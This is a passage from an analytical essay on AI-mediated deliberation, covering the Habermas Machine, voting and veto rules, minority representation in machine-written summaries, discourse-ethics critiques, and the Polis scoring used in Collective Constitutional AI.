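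These results also depend on predicting the dissenting member's ratings correctly. Suppose the reward model wrongly treats her as someone who only wants the assistant to mention family, and predicts that she would give 6 to the statement about family responsibilities and 4 to the statement of disagreement. The family responsibilities statement would then win under the mean, the product and the minimum, and the organisers could report that every member was predicted to agree with it. The free choice statement would still win under the Schulze method. In this case, the mistaken prediction harms her position more than the choice between the mean and the minimum does.

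Using the minimum rating has a drawback in larger groups. If one of 100 members detests the statement of disagreement and rates it 1, it does no better under this rule than free choice, however much the other 99 like it. Ratings also give members a reason to exaggerate. If the dissenting member led the reward model to predict that she would rate family responsibilities at 1 too, the product rule would select the statement of disagreement instead. Members of the majority could do the same. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings partly for this reason, and partly because it is doubtful that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

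### Whether the choice of rule matters in practice

Bakker and colleagues expected the choice of rule to matter and tested it on real groups. They generated statements using the mean, the product and the minimum of predicted ratings, then asked participants to rate them. Statements chosen for a high predicted minimum should also have had a higher minimum in the real ratings, but none of the rules showed the expected advantage. The only statistically significant difference was the opposite of what they expected, because the least satisfied group members rated statements chosen by the mean higher than statements chosen by the minimum.

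The researchers think this may be because statements with a high mean had already raised the lowest ratings. That is plausible and would be good for minorities. But the result would be the same if the 16 drafts were too similar for the rules to choose differently, or if the reward model could not predict the least satisfied member's reaction. In the panel's example, the rules choose different drafts because one draft openly states the disagreement. If the language model never writes such a draft, changing the rule will make little difference.

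Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, are less willing to rely on average results. They call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian" because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. In one of their examples, a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If the voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and slightly more than half prefer the insult, the insult wins. The method prevents similar statements from splitting the vote, but this also makes the 99 neutral statements count as one.

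One proposed guarantee for minorities is the proportional veto core, which goes back to work by Moulin in 1981. A group that makes up 20% of the members can block a statement if all of them prefer more than 80% of the alternatives to it. A group of 30% needs to prefer more than 70%, and so on. At least one statement always survives. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) cites a proof by Moulin that no rule can promise minorities a larger veto than this without sometimes blocking every statement.

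If there were only three statements, the guarantee would not help the dissenting member. She prefers two of the three to free choice, but 67% is not enough to block it. The other four can block a statement if they prefer more than 20% of the alternatives to it, so they can block both of the statements she likes better.

With 16 drafts, she can block the three she likes least. If three of them are versions of "Help users choose freely", which the majority ranks first and she ranks last, she can block all three, and the panel gets one of the other drafts. If there are four versions, she cannot block the fourth, and the majority can block everything else because it prefers those four drafts, 25% of the 16, to all the others. One extra draft changes the outcome, so the designers cannot make the voting fair without also controlling what the language model writes. Chooi and colleagues recognise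 this and want a source of drafts that the voters broadly accept.

A veto also protects people only against the statements they like least. The dissenting member ranks the reworded statement about family responsibilities in the middle, so she would use her veto on the statement about free choice, and the reworded statement could still win.

Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on preferences they generated with ChatGPT for invented people. The Schulze method and simple plurality voting sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, except when they were poorly tuned to the population. Since the voters were simulated, these tests show that the Schulze method can fail a minority but not how often it does so with real groups.

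Designers can also choose a rule between majority rule and the full veto. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes one by Kızılkaya and Kempe in which a single number, *k*, sets the balance. The rule favours the majority when *k* is at its lowest and gives minorities their proportional veto when *k* is at its highest.

Another approach is to consider the least satisfied member while the model is writing. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies social choice to tokens, the pieces of words from which a language model builds a text. It tests this method on topics from the Habermas Machine's published data. For each member, it measures how improbable the finished statement would be if a model were trying to express that member's opinion perfectly, and then takes the worst result in the group. This measure might penalise a rewording more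 than a predicted rating does, because a text about preferences is an unlikely way to express a belief in a duty. But it is still a model's estimate, and the member has no say in it.

### What happened in the experiments

Bakker and colleagues tested a language model with 70 billion parameters on 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups. The participants disagreed about roughly half of the questions. In 41% of those cases, the model produced at least one statement that everyone in the group at least somewhat agreed with. Statements selected with a reward model did better than unselected ones from the same language model, both on average and with each group's least satisfied member.

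To test whether the machine used people's opinions or just wrote agreeable prose, the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated the quality of the writing about the same. So a member's opinion does influence the statement. The difference is modest, though, which suggests that people also agree with much of a statement that ignores what they wrote.

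In 2024, Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, they trained one member to mediate and paid that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat an experienced facilitator.

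The researchers also had 155 outsiders judge the statements. These raters found the machine's texts clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective than those by human mediators, but saw no statistical difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. As outsiders, the raters might easily accept "consider family responsibilities" as a fair mention of the dissenting member's position.

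In the three main experiments, participants reconsidered 1,047 questions after working with the machine. They were initially divided on 803 of them. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of cases and the minority in 20% to 26%, so opinion moved more often towards the majority. The share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39% in one experiment, with similar changes in the others.

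People may move towards the majority because they have heard good arguments, so this movement is not a form of misrepresentation. The researchers found no relationship between how far groups moved towards the majority and how many of the statements the machine showed them leaned that way. But participants in these experiments learned about each other's views only from the machine's statements. If those statements had presented a duty as a preference, the majority would have considered and rejected a view that nobody held.

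In a further experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but received no group statement, and their groups did not become less divided. The researchers conclude that mediation did more than expose people to other views. This finding is ambiguous for anyone who values mutual understanding, because the machine's statements may have explained the opposing view better than its holders could, or they may have made it milder and so easier to accept.

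Minority views sometimes gained support. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

### What the embedding test measures

The main evidence that the Habermas Machine treats minorities fairly comes from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 768 here, that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can then treat texts as points in space and measure the distances between them.

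For each question, Tessler and colleagues embedded a sentence that agreed with a proposal, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and one that disagreed. The line between these two points is the position axis. They then located every opinion and group statement along it. If **a** is the point for agreement, **d** the point for disagreement and **x** the point for some text, its position can be written as

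s = (**x** − **d**) · (**a** − **d**) / |**a** − **d**|².

This value is 0 at the point for disagreement and 1 at the point for agreement. The researchers then estimated how much weight each side's opinions would need to produce the group statement's position.

Suppose the care-home panel is considering a proposal that the assistant should treat care for parents as the user's free choice. The four majority opinions have an average position of 0.9, the dissenting member's is at 0.1, and the group statement is at 0.74. The statement then gives the dissenting member a weight of 0.2, equal to her share of the panel, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

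In the experiments, minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and the first group statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The researchers think the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the machine then takes these objections into account. Participants preferred the revised statements about two thirds of the time, so the extra weight did not make the statements less popular overall. This is good evidence that the machine didn't simply write down the majority's opinion and that the critiques were useful.

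But these weights are averages over many groups, and an average of 0.29 could also come from weights of 0.58 in half of the groups and 0 in the other half. Chooi and colleagues raise this objection and want a guarantee that holds for every group. The position axis is also a rough guide to what people think. Positions correlated at 0.64 with participants' own ratings of the proposal, accounting for about 41% of the variation in those ratings.

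For a dispute about values, the greater difficulty is that the axis measures only which side a text is on and how strongly. For example, the machine might return, "Let users decide, but remind them that family is among their deepest preferences." It might instead return, "Most of us would let users decide, but one of us believes that a son owes his mother care whether he wants to give it or not." Both texts lean towards free choice and make some room for the other side, so they could easily have the same position of 0.74, but the dissenting member would accept only the second as a statement of her view.

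The difference between the two texts might show up in the parts of the 768-number embedding that the test of minority weight leaves out. Even comparing the full embeddings would be risky. "He has a duty to care for her" and "He feels a duty to care for her" share their subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding model may well place them close together. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites 2023 research showing that a summary may suppress minority viewpoints even when it is semantically similar to the text it should match.

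Organisers can therefore use embeddings to check thousands of statements, at almost no cost, for any that lean too far towards the majority. Embeddings cannot establish that a statement describes a value correctly or gives people's reasons for holding it. In their 2026 account, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect for a different reason, that good common ground often contains ideas nobody had put forward at the start. They ask for more research on how to measure the presence of different perspectives. For a panel of five, it is still simpler to ask the dissenting member.

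### Larger groups and machine-written summaries

The Habermas Machine experiments used groups of up to five people, but a public consultation on AI might involve thousands. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from so many people might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables' statements ten at a time until one remains. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over a single step that nobody can check.

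This arrangement could lose the view of a minority that is spread evenly across the tables. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people believe in the duty to parents and the organisers assign seats at random. On average, believers will be a majority at fewer than one of the 100 tables. If each table's statement follows its majority, the duty will barely appear in the statements that reach the next level, although one person in five believes in it. Organisers could prevent this by passing up each table's recorded disagreements along with its agreed text.

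The best available figures on larger groups come from summaries rather than group statements. A summary is supposed to report what people said, and nobody has to endorse it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models. It first collected 4,500 human assessments of machine-written summaries and used most of them to train an automatic judge, which estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a particular person's opinion.

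The researchers then gave the models 1,000 opinions from people in the United States about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes their lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than it represented the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. On this scale, 0.125 equals one point on a five-point rating, so the largest gap is a little over half a point. The overall scores of the best and worst models differed by about as much.

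The researchers also used embeddings to identify a second kind of minority: opinions that were unusual among those on the same side or the same topic. For most models, the summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 on average for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap fell to between 0.001 and 0.002, so the sizes of the groups don't explain the result.

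The two methods identified largely different people, with less than 10% overlap. Some people who felt they were in the minority had written fairly ordinary opinions, often in uncertain language. Some who had written unusual opinions did not think of themselves as a minority. One of them used AI to help ferment kombucha, a detail that a good summary of 1,000 opinions can leave out. The dissenting member could fall into both groups, since she knows that most people disagree with her and gives reasons that few others give. The study does not report separately on people like her.

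Its results depend on the automatic judge, whose ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. The judge might give lower scores to vague or unusual opinions whatever the summary says, and the test with random opinions would not reveal this. But the same pattern appeared under two definitions of a minority and across models from several companies, so summaries probably do under-represent minorities to some degree, though the size of the effect is less certain. Organisers who check their summaries with an ordinary chatbot can expect worse results, since the best general-purpose model in the comparison reached a correlation of about 0.20.

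Research on other kinds of text suggests the same. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) reports earlier findings that language models struggle to represent different groups fairly, within a single summary and across a collection of summaries. A bias across a collection is easy to miss. Leaving out a small objection may look reasonable in any one report, but if all 50 reports in a collection leave out the same people, readers won't find those people's views in any of them. The paper proposes further training to reduce both problems.

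Organisers who cannot retrain a model can change their instructions to it. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, drew on research showing that people reason better about statistics presented as frequencies, such as "20 out of 100". They found that frequency-based instructions made language models' summaries of opinions fairer, especially with larger models. For the larger panel, such instructions might produce the sentence "20 of the 100 members objected to treating care for parents as a preference." Before anyone publishes this sentence, the 20 should check that it gives their objection correctly, because some of them may believe that only the mother can waive the duty and others that nobody can.

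## Whether an endorsed statement is the agreement that discourse ethics asks for

Suppose the Habermas Machine works as intended. It produces a statement about the son and his mother, the dissenting member confirms that it reports her view correctly, and all five panel members endorse it. Each member has still only approved a text, alone at a keyboard, whereas Habermas's discourse principle requires acceptance based on reasons. The designers named the machine after Habermas because they read him as saying that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Several critics think that endorsing a statement is not the agreement discourse ethics requires.

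### What an endorsement records

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but worries that a system for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusiveness and the kind of rationality implicit in it.

Three majority members of the care-home panel might each rate the sentence "The assistant should first ask what the mother wants" at 6 out of 7 for different reasons. One is convinced by the dissenting member's reasons, another thinks the sentence seems harmless, and the third expects nothing better. Habermas would count only the first as agreeing with the dissenting member. But Tessler and colleagues designed the machine to maximise approval ratings, which are identical in all three cases.

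Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, points out that groups can agree on a conclusion without sharing the reasoning behind it, or share the reasoning and still disagree sharply about the conclusion. He uses the Deliberative Reason Index to tell these cases apart, and organisers could apply it before and after a group uses the machine. They cannot tell from endorsement figures alone whether members' reasons changed along with their positions. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say they deliberately set aside the quality of people's reasons and concentrated on combining opinions fairly.

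Inclusiveness is a problem because Habermas's principle refers to everyone concerned, while the reward model predicts only members' reactions. In an open argument, somebody can ask how the mother would see a proposal, but with the machine, a draft that is bad for her loses support only if a member objects on her behalf. Tessler and colleagues answer that digital systems can include very large groups, which narrows the gap between the people who take part and the people affected. This would help care-home residents who can write a paragraph, but a mother with advanced dementia would still need someone to speak for her.

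According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe also thinks that people must be able to contest how a system represents them. The machine allows this once, in its single round of critiques. The paper proposes letting participants challenge individual clauses, with more challenges for people in small groups. It suggests giving each person 3 + 2(1 − *p*) challenges per round, where *p* is their group's share of the participants. The dissenting member would then get 4.6 challenges and each of the four majority members 3.4. The majority would still have 13.6 in total, so the formula does little to protect her if they use their challenges to remove her view.

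### Whether the machine has to produce agreement

Palomo Hernández argues that the machine treats agreement as a necessary result, while Habermas only asks people to be open to it. On this criticism, the machine's design does not allow the parties to discover that their positions are irreconcilable, and the machine has failed if it produces no agreement.

The machine compares its drafts with each other, so one of them wins even if every member dislikes them all. The procedure therefore always produces a text, but not necessarily the agreement that discourse ethics asks for. The researchers reported that the machine's predecessor often failed to win everyone's agreement in divided groups.

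However, members who only rank the drafts cannot say that the group has no common ground. Organisers could add "We have no shared position" to the list and publish a draft as the group's statement only if every member ranks it above that option. The dissenting member could then stop the panel from presenting "Help users choose freely" as common ground. The majority could still vote to recommend that draft, labelled as a majority recommendation.

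Palomo Hernández is more convincing on what it means to be oriented towards agreement. Habermas expects the speakers themselves to seek agreement, but with the machine, members only report what they think and the software searches for the agreement. The dissenting member could take part without trying to persuade anyone. She could even exaggerate to pull the text in her direction, which Habermas would call strategic action. The designers acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere.

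In their reply, Tessler and colleagues describe a more modest goal than the machine's name suggests. They use "common ground" in the sense it has in linguistics, for propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. They also say that the machine could write statements such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would set the agenda for a later discussion. This would amount to meta-consensus about the options or the dispute, although the designers use that word to mean accepting an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair.

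A machine that wrote statements of disagreement could report an irreconcilable conflict, so this part of the reply answers Palomo Hernández in principle. But the designers say the statements in their experiments took the form "We believe ABC". The results therefore don't show that people would endorse statements of disagreement as readily, or that a language model would describe the disagreement correctly.

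The definition from linguistics helps them less. The dissenting member might accept "The son is free to decide" for the next ten minutes so that the panel can discuss what the assistant should tell him. That would not mean she agreed to it in Habermas's sense, or even consented to a developer acting on it. If the machine turned her working assumption into a sentence beginning "We believe", and the organisers published it, they would be wrongly counting her as agreeing.

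### Arguing through a mediator

Participants in the experiments never argued with each other. Palomo Hernández counts only four occasions on which they did anything, always in private, and concludes that this is not deliberation. He thinks that when people changed their minds, they did so because the machine imposed a potential agreement on them, not because they exchanged reasons.

His explanation of the changes is too strong, because a group statement can pass on reasons. If a draft includes the sentence "One of us believes that a son owes his mother care because she raised him", the four learn the dissenting member's reason and can respond to it in their critiques. But she sees their response only if the revised statement includes it, and then she cannot answer. Participants in the control group read each other's opinions and did not become less divided, but this doesn't settle the matter,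 because they could not answer each other either.

Volpe's worry about implicit rationality could apply to how the machine chooses between drafts. Because the reward model relies on opinions that members wrote beforehand, it may predict low ratings from the majority for a draft with an unfamiliar argument, even if the argument would have persuaded them. The machine would then favour texts that suit people's existing views over texts that might change them. Participants can introduce new arguments through their critiques, but the same kind of prediction decides which revisions they see.

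Tessler and colleagues defend private participation by arguing that people may be more honest when others cannot judge them. Private participation would spare the dissenting member from describing her father's last years to four strangers. But she would have little anonymity on a panel of five, since the others could probably guess who had written about duty.

They also limit their claims to the writing of statements, and assume that other people or systems will manage the discussion. A human facilitator could let the panel argue for an afternoon, ask the machine for drafts and edit them before anyone votes. Then the objection that nobody argues would apply only to the tested protocol. Palomo Hernández says he has examined the published design, not the machine's use in practice. But organisers who added a real discussion would give up much of the machine's speed, since the whole procedure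 took only about 15 minutes per question in the experiments.

### What participants learn about each other

The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a different objection in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* (2024), a post on a computing magazine's blog. The researchers measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether people came to respect their opponents or understand them better. Without such measurements, he argues, nobody can tell whether a group has dealt with its disagreement or only accepted a wording. He thinks that friction and emotional reactions help people discover which values are at stake, and that a system that bypasses them leaves out much of the work of deliberation.

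Tessler and colleagues reply with survey results from the Habermas Machine experiments. Participants frequently reported learning about other viewpoints and about the issue. A majority of the time they felt they had influenced the outcome, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Tessler and colleagues also cite research on a Stanford platform where an automated moderator did as well as human moderators on statements such as "I learned a lot about people very different from me". Participants on that platform talked to each other by video while software managed the conversation, so the finding supports automated moderation but provides little evidence about keeping people apart.

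So the designers did ask about learning, which partly answers the objection, but self-reported learning is still weak evidence of mutual understanding. If the machine's output had led the four to believe wrongly that the dissenting member's deepest preference was to look after her family, they could still sincerely have reported learning about another viewpoint. A better test would be to have each side write down what the other believes and why, and have the other side mark the answer. Organisers could add this test to any of the experiments without changing the machine.

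The surveys hardly cover respect. Tessler and colleagues concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent when people deal only with a mediator. They leave open whether people need these to write a good proposal and stand by it later. An organiser who wants the losing side to keep accepting a rule probably needs them, though a developer that wants only a text might do without them.

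Sætra also warns that people who consider a machine neutral may examine its statements less critically, which would make it what he calls a "consensus machine". Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices, such as the ranking method or the tuning of the model. For instance, a participant who thought the machine had found the fairest text might not realise that the Schulze method ignores how strongly anyone dislikes a draft.

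Tessler and colleagues worry about the opposite reaction, in which people distrust a result because an algorithm produced it. The evidence they and Sætra offer does not show which reaction would be more common in a real dispute. Sætra calls for research on whether people judge identical statements differently when they come from a machine. Researchers could show the four the same rewording of the dissenting member's duty, telling two that a person wrote it, and repeat this with many panels. If people found it fairer when they thought a machine had written it, Sætra's fear would be justified. The designers recommend explaining the machine and letting members inspect its predictions, which should reduce both unearned trust and suspicion.

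### Who decides to look for agreement

The criticisms so far leave open whether a better machine could satisfy discourse ethics. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026), denies that better training or a better objective could solve the problem. She follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict in ways that nobody can finally resolve. On her view, democracy manages these conflicts openly and lets the losing side keep its standing, so that people can challenge decisions later. An AI system must optimize for something, and if its designers choose agreement, they have decided before anyone takes part that participants should seek agreement.

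The argument applies to more than software. A facilitator who asks for common ground has also chosen an aim in advance, and so has an assembly that agrees to end with a vote. Wichers accepts that every method of listening to citizens involves such choices. She objects that people subject to an algorithm cannot contest the choices built into it, even when the code is published.

Organisers could partly answer this objection by letting the panel discuss its aim before using the machine. The members could ask for a shared recommendation or for an accurate account of their disagreement. But if the four outvoted the dissenting member on this choice too, she would lose the same dispute at an earlier stage, so it would be safer to commission both texts.

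Berlin's view of values does not rule out every kind of agreement either. Even if filial duty and personal freedom are irreconcilable, the five could still agree that these values conflict and agree on what the assistant should say to a son for now. Berlin himself wanted an "uneasy equilibrium" between conflicting values, which people can hardly maintain without agreeing on some arrangements. But his argument counts against a text that suggests the conflict has gone away.

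Wichers distinguishes tools that contribute to democratic conflict from tools that replace it. She places the Habermas Machine in the second group, unlike the chatbot of the Japanese party Team Mirai, which left politicians to decide what to do with voters' views. The designers reply that the machine's outputs are proposals, which people can criticise, revise, approve or reject, and that it should not produce binding policy on its own. This is a fair answer for the machine as they describe it, since they have used it only in experiments, but it does not stop an organiser from treating an endorsed statement as final. If a developer trained a model on the statement without further debate, the proposal would become a rule for millions of users.

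Palomo Hernández and Wichers also object that the participants did not choose the questions. A language model generated them from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. In discourse ethics, anyone may challenge the question as well as the answers. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could use the machine on its own questions, so this is a fault of the experiments rather than the machine. A company could easily repeat it by asking how an assistant should help a son choose a care home, which excludes the view that the assistant should not advise him on this at all.

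### Agreement between delegates

Palomo Hernández wants results to remain open to challenge after the discussion ends. This is difficult when people have to be present, because they run out of time. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that avoids this problem by having AI agents deliberate for people. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It joins discussions at intervals she sets, choosing those for which it judges its notes sufficient. In each discussion, it writes an opinion in her name, ranks the available statements and may add one of its own. The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, and does so again whenever a new statement arrives or a user corrects her agent. A discussion stays open indefinitely unless its creator closes it.

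People hardly use this openness. Of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been content, but Low and colleagues found signs that the agents were not expressing what was particular to their users. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 (out of a maximum of 1) to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

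The researchers suspect that the language model's own view of a topic appears in place of the user's. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who make time for an interview may already have more distinctive views. Flechtner reports a related result from 1,980 discussions among groups of five language-model agents, which did not represent particular people. The groups were about a third as diverse as human assemblies. Their reasons and preferences became only slightly more consistent, mainly on tractable questions and less on ethically contested ones such as the panel's.

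Suppose the dissenting member's agent has recorded that family matters a great deal to her. While she is asleep, it joins a discussion about care homes and writes that families deserve strong support. The other four members' agents rank a statement saying this highly, and it wins. A lawyer can sign a contract for a client who never heard the negotiations, and agents could similarly settle a text if their users authorised them and later ratified the result. Delegates can therefore reach an agreement on a text while each side keeps its own reasons.

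Discourse ethics asks for an agreement that chatbots cannot reach on people's behalf, because the people concerned must themselves be convinced. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that chatbots do not qualify as communicative agents in Habermas's framework. They adapt to what users type, but do not reflect on the norms that guide their conduct and change that conduct accordingly. If this is right, chatbots that agree with each other have not convinced each other either.

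Even the agents' agreement on a text is uncertain. To test this agreement, Low and colleagues had language models judge, from each agent's profile and opinion, whether the platform's winning statement represented that agent better than a text written by a single model. One judge preferred the winning statement in 62% of its clear verdicts, and another in 93%. The gap between the judges is a reason for caution, and the researchers did not ask the users in this test.

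Mutual understanding is even harder to delegate. Even if the four members' agents interpret the dissenting member's duty perfectly, the four members still cannot say what she believes. Low and colleagues acknowledge that most of the change deliberation is supposed to produce in people happens among the agents, if it happens at all. A user might learn something by reading the winning statement, but if the user later edits it, the platform cannot distinguish a change of mind from a correction of the agent's misrepresentation. The researchers suggest asking the user which it was.

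The agents could also bring the discussion back to their users by showing each of the four what the dissenting member wrote, asking him to restate it, and sending his version to her for correction. The four would then have to do the reading and writing themselves, which would take up much of the time the platform was built to save.

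## Systems that select statements for an AI model's written principles

Polis is an open-source platform where participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Taking part requires less effort than a panel discussion, but people still speak for themselves rather than through agents. The software picks out the statements that people with different opinions support but, unlike the Habermas Machine, doesn't write any. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project have used Polis to choose principles for training a language model, so its scoring formula has already affected which of the public's values reached an AI system.

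### How Polis groups people and scores statements

On Polis, organisers post a question and usually a few example statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) gives the length limit as 140 characters. Within that limit, the dissenting member of the care-home panel could write "A son owes his mother care because she raised him". She would need more statements to say that he cannot pay someone to take over and that only his mother can release him, and people would vote on each one separately. Because participants cannot reply to each other, Polis is closer to a survey whose participants write the questions than to deliberation.

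Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software finds groups of like-minded people from their votes, without analysing what the statements mean. It records each agreement as +1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0, drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, and fills the gaps with the average vote on each statement. It then uses principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, to place the remaining participants on a two-dimensional map where those who vote alike are close together. Finally, it divides the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that separates the groups most clearly.

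In 2015 organisers in Taiwan used Polis for a consultation on whether Uber should be allowed to operate there. After moderation, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. One opinion group favoured Uber and the other opposed it, but both supported compulsory liability insurance and fair regulation. The wording of statements affected whether people agreed with them. Uber's opponents rejected the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that the taxi service could improve.

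Polis ranks statements by group-informed consensus, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus". For each opinion group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

P = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies these estimates across the groups. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and keep a few votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

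Suppose the 100 members of the larger panel all vote on three statements, and Polis puts the 80 and the 20 in separate groups.

| Statement | Agree, of the 80 | Agree, of the 20 | Score as two groups | Score as one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Help users choose freely" | 76 | 2 | 0.13 | **0.77** |
| "Consider family responsibilities" | 60 | 14 | **0.51** | 0.74 |
| "Duty to parents comes first" | 8 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

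The score for free choice, for example, is 77/82 × 3/22, or 0.13. If the software treated everyone as one group, free choice would win. With two groups, the group of 20 can block a statement that 95% of the majority supports, so the majority cannot impose its view.

But the minority's value does even worse than the majority's. The winning sentence, which 14 of the 20 panelists voted for, turns a duty into something for the son to weigh. Some of the 14 may have meant only that a son should think about his family, which nobody on the panel denies, but Polis provides no way to ask them.

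The score also doesn't show why a statement failed. Another statement supported by 25 of the 80 and 6 of the 20 would also get 0.10. That statement would be unpopular in both groups, while nearly all of one group believes "Duty to parents comes first."

Polis also lists the statements that set each group apart, by comparing the group's estimated agreement with everyone else's. The statement that duty comes first would top the 20's list, because they are about eight times as likely as the 80 to agree with it. Whether the minority's value disappears therefore depends on which list the organisers pass on.

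A statement can also report the disagreement. If somebody submitted "The assistant should say that people disagree about whether this is a duty", and 64 of the 80 and 17 of the 20 agreed, it would score 0.65 and win. Polis can select a meta-consensus statement like this, but only if a participant thinks to write one.

### What depends on the clustering

The 20 dissenters are protected only because Polis put them in a group of their own. Suppose the panel also votes on many questions about privacy, which divide it differently, and Polis finds two groups of 50 with ten of the dissenters in each. If everyone votes as before on the statements about parents, and each statement's supporters are split evenly between the groups, free choice scores 0.59 and family responsibilities 0.53, so the majority's statement now wins.

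This could easily happen, because a two-dimensional map leaves out much of what people think. In the Uber consultation, the map's two dimensions accounted for 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes. With at most five groups, a small minority will often share a group with people who disagree with it. Scores also depend on the number of groups, so organisers cannot compare them between consultations. A statement that 85% of every group supports scores about 0.72 with two groups but 0.44 with five.

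Polis also influences which statements people see. The chance that it shows a statement depends on several factors, including the square of the share of people who agree with it. Given the votes in the table and all else equal, participants would see the duty statement about an eighth as often as the one about free choice. Other factors favour new statements and those that help to separate the groups, which would partly offset this difference.

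### Whether Polis finds a consensus

Connor argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". She describes a civic association near Amsterdam that stopped using the platform after one trial. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw no connection in substance between the statements that Polis presented as the group's consensus. He thought people could reach a real consensus only by talking in person. Connor's explanation is that Polis had identified the statements using only people's votes, not the content that he was judging.

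One organiser's disappointing experience is weak evidence about a tool that governments have used for years, but Connor is right about what the software measures. A high score means that people in every group accepted the same wording. This resembles an overlapping consensus, except that nobody has checked whether each side has its own reasons for supporting the statement or merely finds it harmless. Small and colleagues write of "rough consensus" and present the results as material for later discussion. In Taiwan, organisers followed the online vote with face-to-face meetings.

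Pentland and Tsai (2024), in *Toward building deliberative digital media*, are more optimistic. Without a reply button, it is hard to start a quarrel. On their account, participants also have to vote on other people's statements before adding their own, so they learn what others think. The map shows them where the groups agree and may encourage them to write statements that both sides will support. Pentland and Tsai suggest that this may explain reports that Polis narrows divisions, and they support the explanation mostly with research on other systems.

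If they are right about the incentive, the dissenting member can win votes from both groups by writing "Family matters", but not by writing what she believes.

### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project turned Polis votes into a model's principles. They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, representative in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own.

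The researchers kept 275 statements after removing any that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model couldn't do so. Polis found two opinion groups. The paper gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants, but one group was clearly almost twice as large as the other.

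The researchers then ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose that number to match Anthropic's existing constitution, so that the training method would work as usual. The resulting cut-off of 0.723 did not come from any theory of how much agreement is enough.

The resulting standard was demanding. With two groups, a statement needed support from about 85% of each, or from everyone in one and 72% of the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as majority rule. It is right that most participants supported the chosen principles, but simple majority rule would have passed far more statements. Half of the 275 scored at least 0.70, and the researchers rejected many that most people in both groups supported.

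Huang and colleagues conclude that people largely agreed about how AI should behave. They measured polarization as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed with a statement and the share who disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score when seven people agree for every one who disagrees. This is high agreement, but a small, united minority barely raises the index. A statement that a tenth of the participants firmly rejected and everybody else supported would score 0.20 and count as less polarizing than the median.

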